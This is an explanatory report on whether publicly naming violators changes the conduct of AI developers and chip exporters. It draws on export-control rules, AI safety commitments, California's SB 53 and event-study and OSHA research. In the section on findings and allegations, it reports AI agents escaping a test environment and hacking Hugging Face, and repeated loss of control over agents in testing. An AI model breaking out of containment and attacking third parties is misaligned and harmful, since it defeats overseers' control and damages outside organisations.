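# Whether public naming of violators changes the conduct of AI developers and chip suppliers

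## What public naming is and how it could change a company's conduct

Public naming means publishing a finding or accusation that a particular company has broken a rule or a promise. In the AI industry, the companies named can be in very different legal positions. A developer that promised the White House in 2023 to test its models before release faces no penalty under that promise if it skips the tests, so bad publicity and whatever follows from it may be the only penalty. A chip supplier that ships advanced processors to a barred buyer in China already risks heavy fines, and the people who arranged the sale risk prison, so bad publicity adds to penalties set in law.

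### Who names companies, and how firmly

Regulators name companies when they announce penalties, and legislators do so in hearings and open letters. Journalists, academic researchers, campaign groups and rival firms cannot punish anyone, but they often find what regulators miss. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit such outsiders with exposing biased algorithms in hiring, criminal justice and public health. In another of their examples, the US government's regular test of facial recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups for years, and began to do so after outside researchers published their own audit. But outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get confidential information, while every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other industries gave auditors some route to it.

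Accusations also differ in whether they have been confirmed. A finding is a violation that a regulator, court or audit has established, or that the company has admitted. Any other accusation is an allegation. The accusation against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, became a finding when the company pleaded guilty in July 2025 to exporting without a licence.

Many cases mix findings with allegations. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of misleading the public. OpenAI had itself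 announced that its models carried out the attack, so that part is a finding. The claims that it knowingly used a flawed test environment and deceived people about its precautions are allegations. No court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) appeared, but a company can lose customers even over an allegation that later fails in court.

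### The rules at issue

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces American export controls. Exporters need a BIS licence to sell advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China or in another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may supply with controlled US goods without a licence. Diversion means moving goods to a buyer or country for which BIS gave no licence. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes one example, a December 2025 Justice Department case against a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong.

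The rules on which chip sales are lawful change over time. BIS said in its annual report for 2025 that it had restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, which exporters could previously ship without a licence. In January 2026 the government loosened its treatment of some advanced chips. Officials had refused licences for these chips by default, but they now consider each application individually if the exporter meets security, testing and production criteria, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Anyone who accuses a supplier of a violation therefore has to say which chip it sold, to whom and on what date.

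The maximum penalties are severe. BIS's *Penalties* page lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The civil maximum, as of January 2025, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which makes it illegal for other businesses to take part with that company in exporting controlled US goods. A firm that depends on trading American technology could survive most fines more easily than the loss of its export privileges.

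AI developers, by contrast, began with promises. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House; eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the companies promised:

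- to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming")
- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content
- to report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests
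- to study risks to society
- to apply AI to large social problems.

The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covering the same issues came into force. They carried no penalties, and nobody set up a way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues also found some of the wording too vague to tell what would count as keeping a promise, which makes it hard to accuse a company of breaking one.

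The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model poses them. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. No authority could enforce these promises either, but outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published thresholds.

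California has since turned part of this into law with SB 53, enacted in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

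New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the think tank AEI notes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

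Older laws that weren't written with AI in mind also apply to developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. In Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, the Associated Press reports Attorney General Bonta's claim that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. If a court accepts that theory, a company could face penalties for untrue statements about safety even if it had no legal duty to make any.

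AI developers now face some binding sanctions, but these are often weak. Under SB 53 a developer writes the framework that it must then obey, so it can make compliance easy by writing a vague one. In the OpenAI case, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total $400,000. A court could count violations quite differently. The state is also asking for an order to change OpenAI's practices and for the surrender of profits, either of which could cost far more.

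### From a finding to a change in conduct

Public naming can change a company's conduct only through a series of steps, any of which can fail, because publicity alone does not penalize the company. Somebody has to find or allege a violation, and enough people have to hear about it. Some of those people have to believe it, hold the company responsible and have a way to penalize it. Managers then have to conclude that changing the company's conduct is the best way to avoid the penalty.

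Under SB 53, California could learn of a serious failure without the public ever learning which company was responsible. The incident reports that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. The same exemption covers employees' reports of danger. The Act protects employees who take such reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act, but its list does not include journalists. The legislators' reason for the exemption, recorded in the Act, is that details of an incident could themselves threaten public safety.

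A named company can dispute what customers believe about it. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. A customer who accepts this has little reason to move to a competitor.

How much public naming hurts a company depends on who is angry. A counterparty, such as a customer, investor, employee or supplier, can stop dealing with the company. A third party is harmed without having any such dealings. For example, an organisation that a developer's AI agents break into may buy nothing from that developer, so it has no business to withdraw. It can complain publicly, sue or go to a regulator, but each of those works only if it gets someone else to act.

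Public naming may change the conduct of the named company (specific deterrence), of other companies that see it named (general deterrence), or both. For example, a penalty notice might have no effect on a smuggler who has already closed his firm but might still lead a distributor elsewhere to check its customers.

### When breaking the rule pays

A simple decision rule shows how fines and reputation combine. Let G be the company's gain from a violation, p the chance that it incurs a legal penalty and F the size of that penalty. Let q be the chance that someone publicly names it, and R its reputational loss: the fall in the company's value after the naming, beyond fines and legal costs. For a company with traded shares, economists estimate R from the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus what the market's movement that day would predict. The violation does not pay if

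pF + qR > G

In a hypothetical case, a violation would earn a company $50 million and carry a 20% chance of a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $20 million, so the expected reputational loss must exceed the remaining $30 million to deter the violation. If the chance of public naming is 10%, the reputational loss from being named, R, must exceed $300 million. If the company then publishes less about its operations and halves that chance to 5%, R must exceed $600 million, even though the company's conduct has not improved and its critics have not become more forgiving.

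These figures set q below p, which assumes that some penalties are not publicised. If an agency publicises every penalty, q cannot be lower than p. If both were 20%, R would need to exceed only $150 million.

The table applies the same calculation to the rules described above, with G at $50 million and p at 0.2 throughout. The $100 million export sale and the $20 billion turnover are invented too.

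| What the company breaks | Maximum fine | Expected fine | R must exceed, if q = 0.1 | R must exceed, if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voluntary promise | none | $0 | $500m | $1,000m |
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | $0.2m | $498m | $996m |
| US export rules, on a $100m sale | $200m | $40m | $100m | $200m |
| EU rules, on $20bn turnover | $600m | $120m | no loss needed | no loss needed |

On these assumptions, a single SB 53 fine deters little more than no fine at all, so almost all the deterrence has to come from reputation. The statute may matter more by raising q, because it requires developers to publish documents that outsiders can compare with events. For the chip exporter, most of the deterrence comes from the fine, provided that p is as high as 20%. The EU row depends even more on p, because a maximum fine won't deter a company that expects the Commission never to impose it.

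The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) quotes David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, as saying that companies too often treat penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* carries a similar statement from him. In the terms of the rule, Peters believes that pF is often smaller than G. He said this while asking Congress to raise the maximum penalties, and neither account includes a measurement to support his judgement. BIS also reported that the civil and criminal penalties it imposed rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025.

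The rule treats a violation as a choice, but some violations are mistakes. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports, twice the value of the transactions. According to BIS, as reported by Miller Chevalier, the company's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test. In the case of the German manufacturer Bosch, BIS blamed a small compliance team without enough expertise. A higher expected cost might have led both companies to spend more on compliance, but their managers may never have compared a fine with a gain. The rule also fits prison sentences badly, because the person who serves the sentence is seldom the one who collects the profit. For an AI developer, G can be impossible to observe, because the gain from skipping a test may be a few weeks' lead over a competitor.

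### How companies respond

A company that faces bad publicity can do several things about it, and only one of them is what its critics usually want.

Correction means that the company stops or repairs the conduct that others named it for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls on agents and testing them in more isolated environments. These changes would count as correction if OpenAI made them and the new environments do contain the agents.

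A cosmetic response changes documents, job titles or public statements but not the company's conduct. It lowers R, because audiences think better of the company, but does not change G. Raji and colleagues describe a similar case at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The company advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation, but did not address the legal challenges to how it had gathered photographs of faces.

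Concealment means disclosing less, which makes the next violation harder to find and so lowers q. SB 53 makes lying riskier, since a materially misleading statement is itself a violation, but a developer may still redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

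In promise withdrawal, a company weakens or drops a commitment that others could accuse it of breaking, then continues the same conduct without breaking a promise. California law allows for this, but a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The withdrawal therefore becomes public, which may itself damage the company's reputation.

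Displacement occurs when the conduct moves to a company that nobody has named. It is a particular danger in the chip trade, where enforcement cases have involved front companies, false statements about the end user and ownership structures that hide the final recipient. A smuggling network that loses one trading firm to a public accusation can register another. Even if the named firm's sales to China fall to zero, the number of chips arriving there may not change.

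### Four questions for every case

Researchers often can't measure a company's conduct directly because they can see only what it publishes. Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories of the White House commitments on their public disclosures, and 11 of them received zero for protecting model weights. Some of the 11 may have had poor security, but others, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, may have had good security and not disclosed it. A rise in those scores next year would show that the companies had disclosed more, but not whether they had protected their model weights any better.

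A developer might improve its testing after an accusation because the whole industry was improving. Researchers can check for this by comparing it with competitors that nobody named over the same months. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and each one watches what happens to the others, so naming one can also change how the rest behave, an effect called general deterrence. If a study finds no difference between named and unnamed developers, naming may have affected both.

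The effect of public naming is hard to isolate when a legal threat arrives at the same time. Within four months of OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, California had opened an investigation, served a subpoena and filed suit. Any improvement that autumn could be partly due to embarrassment, legal pressure or engineers' alarm at what their own system had done. The timing of each step helps a little, since a change made before any official took an interest cannot be a response to a subpoena, though managers may have expected one.

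A change in conduct may not last, because a company can tighten its procedures while reporters are asking questions and relax them once the reporters stop. Investigators can later check export records and published frameworks, and SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Conduct inside a laboratory leaves fewer public traces. Developers send California summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these are confidential, so a return to the old practice could go unnoticed until the next incident.

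## What being named costs a listed company

Economists estimate a listed company's reputational loss with an event study, which compares the share's return around an announcement with its normal return. Researchers have applied the method to breaches of US export controls and US financial sanctions, two kinds of violation that resemble chip smuggling.

### How an event study works

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied companies that British regulators punished between 2001 and 2011.

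1. Estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The researchers take about a year of daily returns from before the announcement and fit the line: predicted return = α + β × market return. β is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move.
2. For each day around the announcement, subtract the predicted return from the actual one to get the abnormal return.
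3. Add up the abnormal returns over a short window. Armour and colleagues mainly used three days, from the day before the announcement to the day after, in case the news leaked early or investors reacted late.
4. Multiply the total by the company's market value before the announcement, which converts it to money.
5. Subtract the fine, any compensation and other legal costs. The remainder is the reputational loss.

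Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a regulator names it, the market rises by 0.5%, so the company's predicted return is 0.6%. Its shares instead fall by 1.0%, an abnormal return of -1.6%. If the abnormal returns on the day before and the day after are -0.1% and -0.3%, the three-day total is -2.0%, a loss of $200 million. If the fine and legal costs come to $50 million, the remaining $150 million is the reputational loss.

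A single company's result means little, because share prices move for many reasons. Researchers therefore average the results from many announcements. They call a result significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

The method also requires the announcement to be news. If investors learned of the violation months earlier, the price has already fallen and the event study won't measure the loss. Armour and colleagues started with 83 announcements about listed companies or their subsidiaries and kept 40. They dropped 28 because some information had come out early, for example through press speculation or the company's own disclosures, and another 15 because the compensation was unknown, the company had changed owners or other news could have moved the price.

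Step 5 can also overstate the loss of reputation, because a share price may fall when investors expect the company to give up a profitable but forbidden business. Armour and colleagues checked for this in the cases that harmed customers or investors, and found no larger losses where the misconduct had clearly raised profits. The problem could be worse for a chip supplier, because if a smuggling case leads investors to expect lower sales in China, those lost sales would be included in an event study's estimate of reputational loss.

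### Violations of export controls

Wiggenhorn, Gleason and Sukhwani (2014), in *An Exploratory Examination of Export Control Act Violations*, studied the offence closest to chip smuggling. They used BIS records to identify 75 violations by companies listed on American exchanges between 1995 and 2010. The average abnormal return was -1.15% over the three days around the announcement, which was significant at the 1% level, and -0.41% on the announcement day alone, which was not significant.

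Wiggenhorn and colleagues did not subtract the fines, so the 1.15% includes both legal penalties and reputational loss. Some export fines have been substantial. Raytheon, a defence manufacturer, agreed in 2003 to pay $25 million. Readers can't subtract the fines themselves, because the paper's table of company sizes gives an average market value of about $28 million, which is implausibly low for companies on the main American exchanges.

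The loss depended heavily on where the goods went. Wiggenhorn and colleagues split the violations by whether the country involved ranked worse than the median on Transparency International's corruption index. The three-day return was -2.71% for the 46 violations involving the more corrupt countries and +0.10%, which was not significant, for the other 29. The return was also lower for violations after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, at -1.28%, than for those before, at -0.05%.

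At least some of these figures must be wrong, because the weighted average is -1.62% for the two corruption groups and -0.74% for the two periods, when both should equal the overall -1.15%. The direction of the differences is more credible than their size, since losses were also larger for corrupt destinations and after 2001 in a regression on 59 of the cases. Technology companies did no worse than other companies in the same regression. Wiggenhorn and colleagues suggest that violations involving corrupt countries may have attracted more press coverage or raised more serious security concerns, but they tested neither explanation. They also gave no separate result for China.

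Over the following two years, the violators as a group did not lose value. Companies that had sold to corrupt destinations underperformed by about 16%, while those that had sold elsewhere outperformed by about 28%. An export violation is very unlikely to have caused the 28% outperformance, so the two groups probably differed in other ways, which could also explain the 16% underperformance.

The violators' shares also became riskier. Their average β rose by 0.114 in the year after the violation, so a 10% fall in the market would have lowered their price by about 1.1 percentage points more than before. Investors usually want a higher return on riskier shares, which makes raising money more expensive for the company. But Wiggenhorn and colleagues did not compare the violators with similar companies that nobody had named, so the increase may have had another cause.

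### Sanctions penalties and public attention

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces American sanctions against foreign governments, companies and individuals. In *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience*, Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley (2026) examined 77 announcements of OFAC penalties against listed financial companies between 2003 and 2023. The average penalty was 0.07% of the company's market value, but three large cases, against Lloyds, ING and HSBC, account for nearly all of that average. The paper's main results use only the other 74 cases, in which the penalty averaged 0.002% of market value and never exceeded 0.055%.

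OFAC normally keeps an investigation confidential until it announces the violation and the penalty together, which suits an event study. To check that investors had not found out earlier, Berkowitz and colleagues read the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies must include legal costs in these filings if the costs are probable and can be reasonably estimated. Nasdaq, for example, cooperated with OFAC from 2014 over an Armenian subsidiary that had transferred almost $250 million to Iran, but its filings in the year before OFAC's December 2023 announcement mentioned no possible penalty. The researchers found little advance warning in the other companies' filings either.

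This check can miss early information, because a company may not mention a penalty that is tiny compared with its value, and its filings won't record rumours or press reports. Armour and colleagues also searched the press, and found early information in about a third of their British cases.

Across all 74 announcements, Berkowitz and colleagues found no significant reputational loss. They then divided the announcements by how often Americans had searched Google for "OFAC" in the previous month. In the 39 cases with heavier searching, companies that received larger penalties lost more value. The median penalty was close to zero, so this result concerns the 22 companies in the group with above-median penalties.

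Over the longest window, from nine trading days before the announcement to nine after, each extra dollar of penalty was associated with a fall of about $7.20 in market value. One dollar of that was the penalty itself, and the remaining $6.20 was reputational loss. The table gives the result for each window and the loss it implies for a hypothetical $70 million fine.

| Trading days on each side of the announcement | Reputational loss as a multiple of the penalty | Significant at the 5% level? | Loss beyond a $70m fine |
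|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | no | $77m |
| 2 | 1.9 | yes | $133m |
| 5 | 3.0 | no | $210m |
| 9 | 6.2 | yes | $434m |

Berkowitz and colleagues attribute the growing multiple to investors taking time to absorb what OFAC published. A longer window also leaves more time for unrelated news to move the price.

The 35 cases with fewer Google searches for OFAC showed no significant reputational loss over any window. Adding back Lloyds, ING and HSBC, which OFAC had also penalised when searches were low, did not change the result. However, ten of the 35 announcements came before Google's search data began, so nobody knows how much attention OFAC was getting then.

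The multiple of 6.2 is very imprecise, and given its margin of error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 12. The paper also has a problem with its units. Its summary table gives the standard deviation of abnormal returns over the longest window as 0.084%, which is far too small for bank shares over 19 trading days, so the figure was probably a fraction, equal to 8.4%. If the regressions combined returns in that form with penalties in percent, the true multiples would be about 100 times larger than published. A tiny fine is unlikely to damage a bank's reputation by hundreds of times its amount, so other news about the banks would then be a likelier explanation.

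It is also unclear what role public attention plays. Searches for "OFAC" rose and fell closely with searches for "money laundering", which Berkowitz and colleagues read as a sign of wider public interest in financial crime. But they measured searches before each announcement, so their result doesn't show whether publicity about the case itself increases the loss. They could not divide the sample by press coverage, because the major financial papers they checked had promptly reported only 18% of the 74 announcements. Larger penalties also tended to follow worse conduct, such as money laundering or support for terrorism, so investors may have been reacting to the offence rather than the size of the fine.

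Berkowitz and colleagues nevertheless recommend that OFAC make its announcements when the public is interested in its work. If the same pattern holds for export controls, a BIS penalty notice would cost a chip supplier more when people were already paying attention to smuggling.

### A worked example

Suppose OFAC fines a $100 billion company $70 million, or 0.07% of its value, at a time of heavy searching. If the published multiple of 6.2 is right, the company loses a further $434 million, or 0.43% of its value, for a total cost of $504 million.

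That calculation goes beyond the evidence, because none of the 74 penalties used to estimate the multiple reached 0.07% of market value. For a penalty of average size, 0.002%, the same company would pay $2 million and lose about another $12 million. If few people were searching for OFAC, the best estimate would be no reputational loss.

Even a $434 million loss is small for a company of this size, since many shares move by more than 0.43% on an ordinary day. But it could still exceed the profit from a single illegal sale. In the previous section's example of a $100 million export sale with a 10% chance of public naming, the reputational loss had to exceed $100 million to deter the seller. A $434 million loss would therefore deter the seller, but a $12 million loss would not.

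### Why it matters who was harmed

Earlier research suggests that reputational losses in export and sanctions cases should be small, because the victims are mostly third parties. Customers have a reason to leave or demand better terms when they learn that a company cheats its customers, but may not when they learn that it harmed someone else. The company's future sales, and therefore its value, then stay about the same.

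In a 1993 paper, the economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott studied 132 cases of alleged or proven corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987 and found that the companies lost an average of $60.8 million in value. Fines and other legal costs made up only 5.5% of the loss, according to the University of Washington, which attributes the rest to lost sales and higher costs. Armour and colleagues report that Karpoff and Lott found only small and insignificant losses when the misconduct harmed third parties.

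Investors react strongly when they are the victims of the misconduct. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that companies that had published false accounts suffered a reputational loss more than 7.5 times their legal penalties. That loss excludes the part of the fall in share price that only reversed the inflation caused by the false accounts.

Armour and colleagues tested the distinction on their 40 British cases. In 26, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products or announcing important news late. These companies' shares had an average abnormal return of -2.62% over three days. After subtracting fines and compensation, the researchers estimated the reputational loss at 2.31% of market value.

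In the other 14 cases the company had harmed third parties, mostly by failing to report trades or by breaking anti-money-laundering rules. Their average abnormal return was +0.24%, which was not significantly different from zero, even though their fines were larger relative to company value than those in the customer and investor cases. With only 14 cases, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 2.5%, so it doesn't rule out a loss as large as the 1.15% that Wiggenhorn and colleagues measured.

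In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties. If customers and investors won't punish a company for such harm, fines have to deter it.

### Smuggled chips and unsafe models

Chip smuggling mainly harms third parties, the people whose security the export rules protect. The buyer gets the chips it paid for. The nearest equivalent among the British cases is a bank that fails to check whether its clients are laundering money, as a supplier might fail to check where its chips are going.

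Some of the parties a chip supplier deals with may still have reasons to react. The US government both licenses and buys from many exporters, and according to Wiggenhorn and colleagues, Karpoff and Lott found that share prices fell especially far when companies had defrauded government agencies. Lawful customers may worry that BIS will deny the supplier its export privileges and interrupt their orders. Investors may also object if managers had assured them the company was obeying the rules.

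Whether an unsafe AI model harms customers or outsiders depends on what goes wrong. A model that leaks its users' confidential files harms customers, who can take their business elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outside organisation. If a developer skips a safety test it promised to run, nobody may be harmed at first, but customers who relied on the promise could feel deceived. Armour and colleagues counted misleading advertisements as harm to customers, so by their reasoning a developer might lose more from a false claim about safety than from endangering strangers.

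In practice, the line between the two groups is less clear. A customer may decide that a company careless enough to harm strangers is also likely to mishandle its customers' data. Some investors also object to misconduct that costs them nothing. Berkowitz and colleagues cite work by Oliver Hart, David Thesmar and Luigi Zingales, who estimated that small shareholders would give up roughly $125 on moral grounds to sell their shares in a company that stayed in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But these sales lower the share price only if other investors won't buy at the old price. Berkowitz and colleagues also cite a study by Pankaj Patel and Jack Richter, which found that business incentives mattered more than ethics in companies' decisions to leave Russia.

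### How far the results carry over

All the OFAC cases and 29 of the 40 British ones involved financial companies. A bank's customers can usually move their money to another bank, but a company that needs the most advanced AI chips has few suppliers to choose from. A chip maker that angers its customers may therefore lose less business than a bank would. The export-control study covers more manufacturers, but its most recent case dates from 2010, long before the US restricted AI chips.

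Event studies also need a share price, which most AI developers have not had. Google and Meta are listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious loss of trust in their AI models might barely move their share prices. Armour and colleagues found that larger companies tended to lose a smaller percentage of their value, though not in every version of their analysis.

A fall in share price also doesn't show that a company changed its conduct. Managers may treat the loss as a one-off cost, especially if the price soon recovers. Berkowitz and colleagues infer some deterrence from what American financial companies spend on compliance, which was almost $46 billion in 2022. They roughly calculate that as $11.1 million per company, compared with an average penalty of $3.3 million for the few companies OFAC fined that year. But the $46 billion also covers compliance with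 laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, so it doesn't show how much of the spending is due to OFAC's announcements. It also doesn't show whether the companies OFAC named went on to commit fewer violations.

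## Studies that measured conduct after companies were named

Testing whether public naming changes what companies do requires a record of violations from before and after the naming, preferably one that also covers companies that were not named. Few industries keep such a record. Researchers have found usable ones for workplace safety, drinking water, toxic emissions and face analysis software. Only the face analysis study involves AI, and it has the weakest comparison group.

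### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they oversaw. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters had told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used these thresholds to measure the effect of the releases.

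OSHA's press releases described specific violations. In April 2009 its southeastern office, which already used a $40,000 penalty threshold for press releases, announced penalties of $73,275 against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. The release said the plant had used flexible cords in place of fixed wiring and lacked guardrails. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the first because its penalty was above a threshold. Johnson could therefore compare what happened around workplaces just above and just below the threshold. OSHA never announced the threshold, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just under it. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson also checked that penalties did not bunch on one side of the threshold, and that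 workplaces on either side looked alike before the penalty.

OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so the most likely readers were people at nearby workplaces in the same sector. Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found at those workplaces over the next three years.

The regional offices applied the rule loosely. They sometimes publicised smaller penalties, and often failed to publicise larger ones. Johnson's online appendix shows how he allowed for this:

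1. Neighbours within 5 kilometres of a workplace just above the threshold had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of a workplace just below it.
2. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, so most of the neighbours in the first group had no extra release to react to.
3. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7 per inspection.
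4. The average was 2.3 violations per inspection, so the reduction was 73%.

The effect was smaller when Johnson drew a wider circle around the publicised workplace.

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Average violations per inspection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | 37% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37% |
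| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% |

Johnson concluded that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. He explained the calculation to the trade magazine Safety+Health (*'Regulation by Shaming'*, 2020). In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 50 kilometres, and those workplaces have 30% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Dividing 311 × 30% by 48% gives 194, so Johnson presumably used less rounded figures to reach 210.

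That number is less reliable than the 73%. The calculation assumes that an inspection improves only the inspected workplace, although word of it may also reach the neighbours. On the other hand, it leaves out any improvements at neighbours that OSHA did not later inspect. In the 2017 draft, Johnson put the figure at "at least 40" inspections, with the same 73% reduction within 5 kilometres.

The 73% estimate is imprecise. Johnson's margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations per inspection, and the upper end is impossible because the average is 2.3. Relying on inspections is also a problem because many follow an accident or a worker's complaint. If a press release changes who complains, it also changes which workplaces OSHA inspects. Johnson therefore looked separately at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties at neighbouring workplaces fell about as much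 in these as in the full set, but the result narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

### The publicised workplaces themselves

The evidence is weaker for the workplaces OSHA named than for their neighbours. At later inspections, workplaces just above the threshold had 1.4 fewer violations than those just below it, from an average of 2.5. When Johnson excluded inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.64 and was no longer statistically significant. Only 254 inspections remained, so the sample may have been too small to detect an effect of the releases.

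Even the larger estimate is hard to believe. Between October 2009 and November 2012, crossing the threshold raised a workplace's chance of a press release by about 20 percentage points. Dividing the drop of 1.4 violations by 0.20 implies that a release led to seven fewer violations per inspection, almost three times the average number there were to begin with. Chance or some other difference between the workplaces probably explains much of the result.

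Johnson's study is therefore good evidence that naming a violator deters other companies (general deterrence), but poor evidence that it deters the named company (specific deterrence). It supports naming an AI developer to warn its competitors more than naming it to change its own conduct.

### Why the neighbours reacted

Employers might have cleaned up because they feared bad publicity, or because the release reminded them that OSHA could fine them. Johnson favours a version of the first explanation, in which employers feared what their workers would do with the publicity. Within 10 kilometres of a publicised workplace, violations fell by about 1.8 per inspection in counties with strong unions and did not fall in counties with weak ones.

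In "right-to-work" states, which forbid contracts that oblige workers to pay union fees, Johnson estimated that a press release increased violations slightly, by 0.16 per inspection. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 0.3, from an average of 1.9. This is the most informative null result in this literature because the same agency issued the same kind of release under the same rule as in other states, but it had little or no effect where workers had less power to act on it.

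Small newspapers were more likely than large ones to cover a press release, and violations fell about three times as much where the main newspaper served few postal areas as where it served many. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), a summary of Johnson's paper, warns that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make the method less effective.

But strong unions could also make fines more likely. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used the same threshold to study workers' tips to OSHA. Their data cover 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023. After a release, tips about other workplaces in the same county and industry rose by about 15%, or 0.72 extra tips over six months. The increase was concentrated in highly unionised states, and tips did not rise significantly when news outlets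 ignored the release. OSHA then carried out more inspections and found more violations.

An employer near a strong union may therefore have feared an inspector's visit more than a damaged reputation. The union could have raised both p, the chance of a legal penalty, and R, the reputational loss, in the decision rule for when a violation is profitable. Neither study separates the two effects. The OSHA results are therefore limited evidence about voluntary AI promises, because a developer that sees critics embarrass a competitor over a broken promise has no fine to fear.

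The two studies also differ on how long the effect lasts. Heese and Leonelli found that the extra tips stopped after about six months, while Johnson's estimates show no clear sign of fading over three years. Both could be right, since safety improvements such as guardrails can stay in place after workers have forgotten the article that prompted them. Heese and Leonelli also report 144 fewer injuries in total over the two years after a release. Their paper gives the underlying reduction as 0.48%, but the total comes to 144 only if the reduction was 48%.

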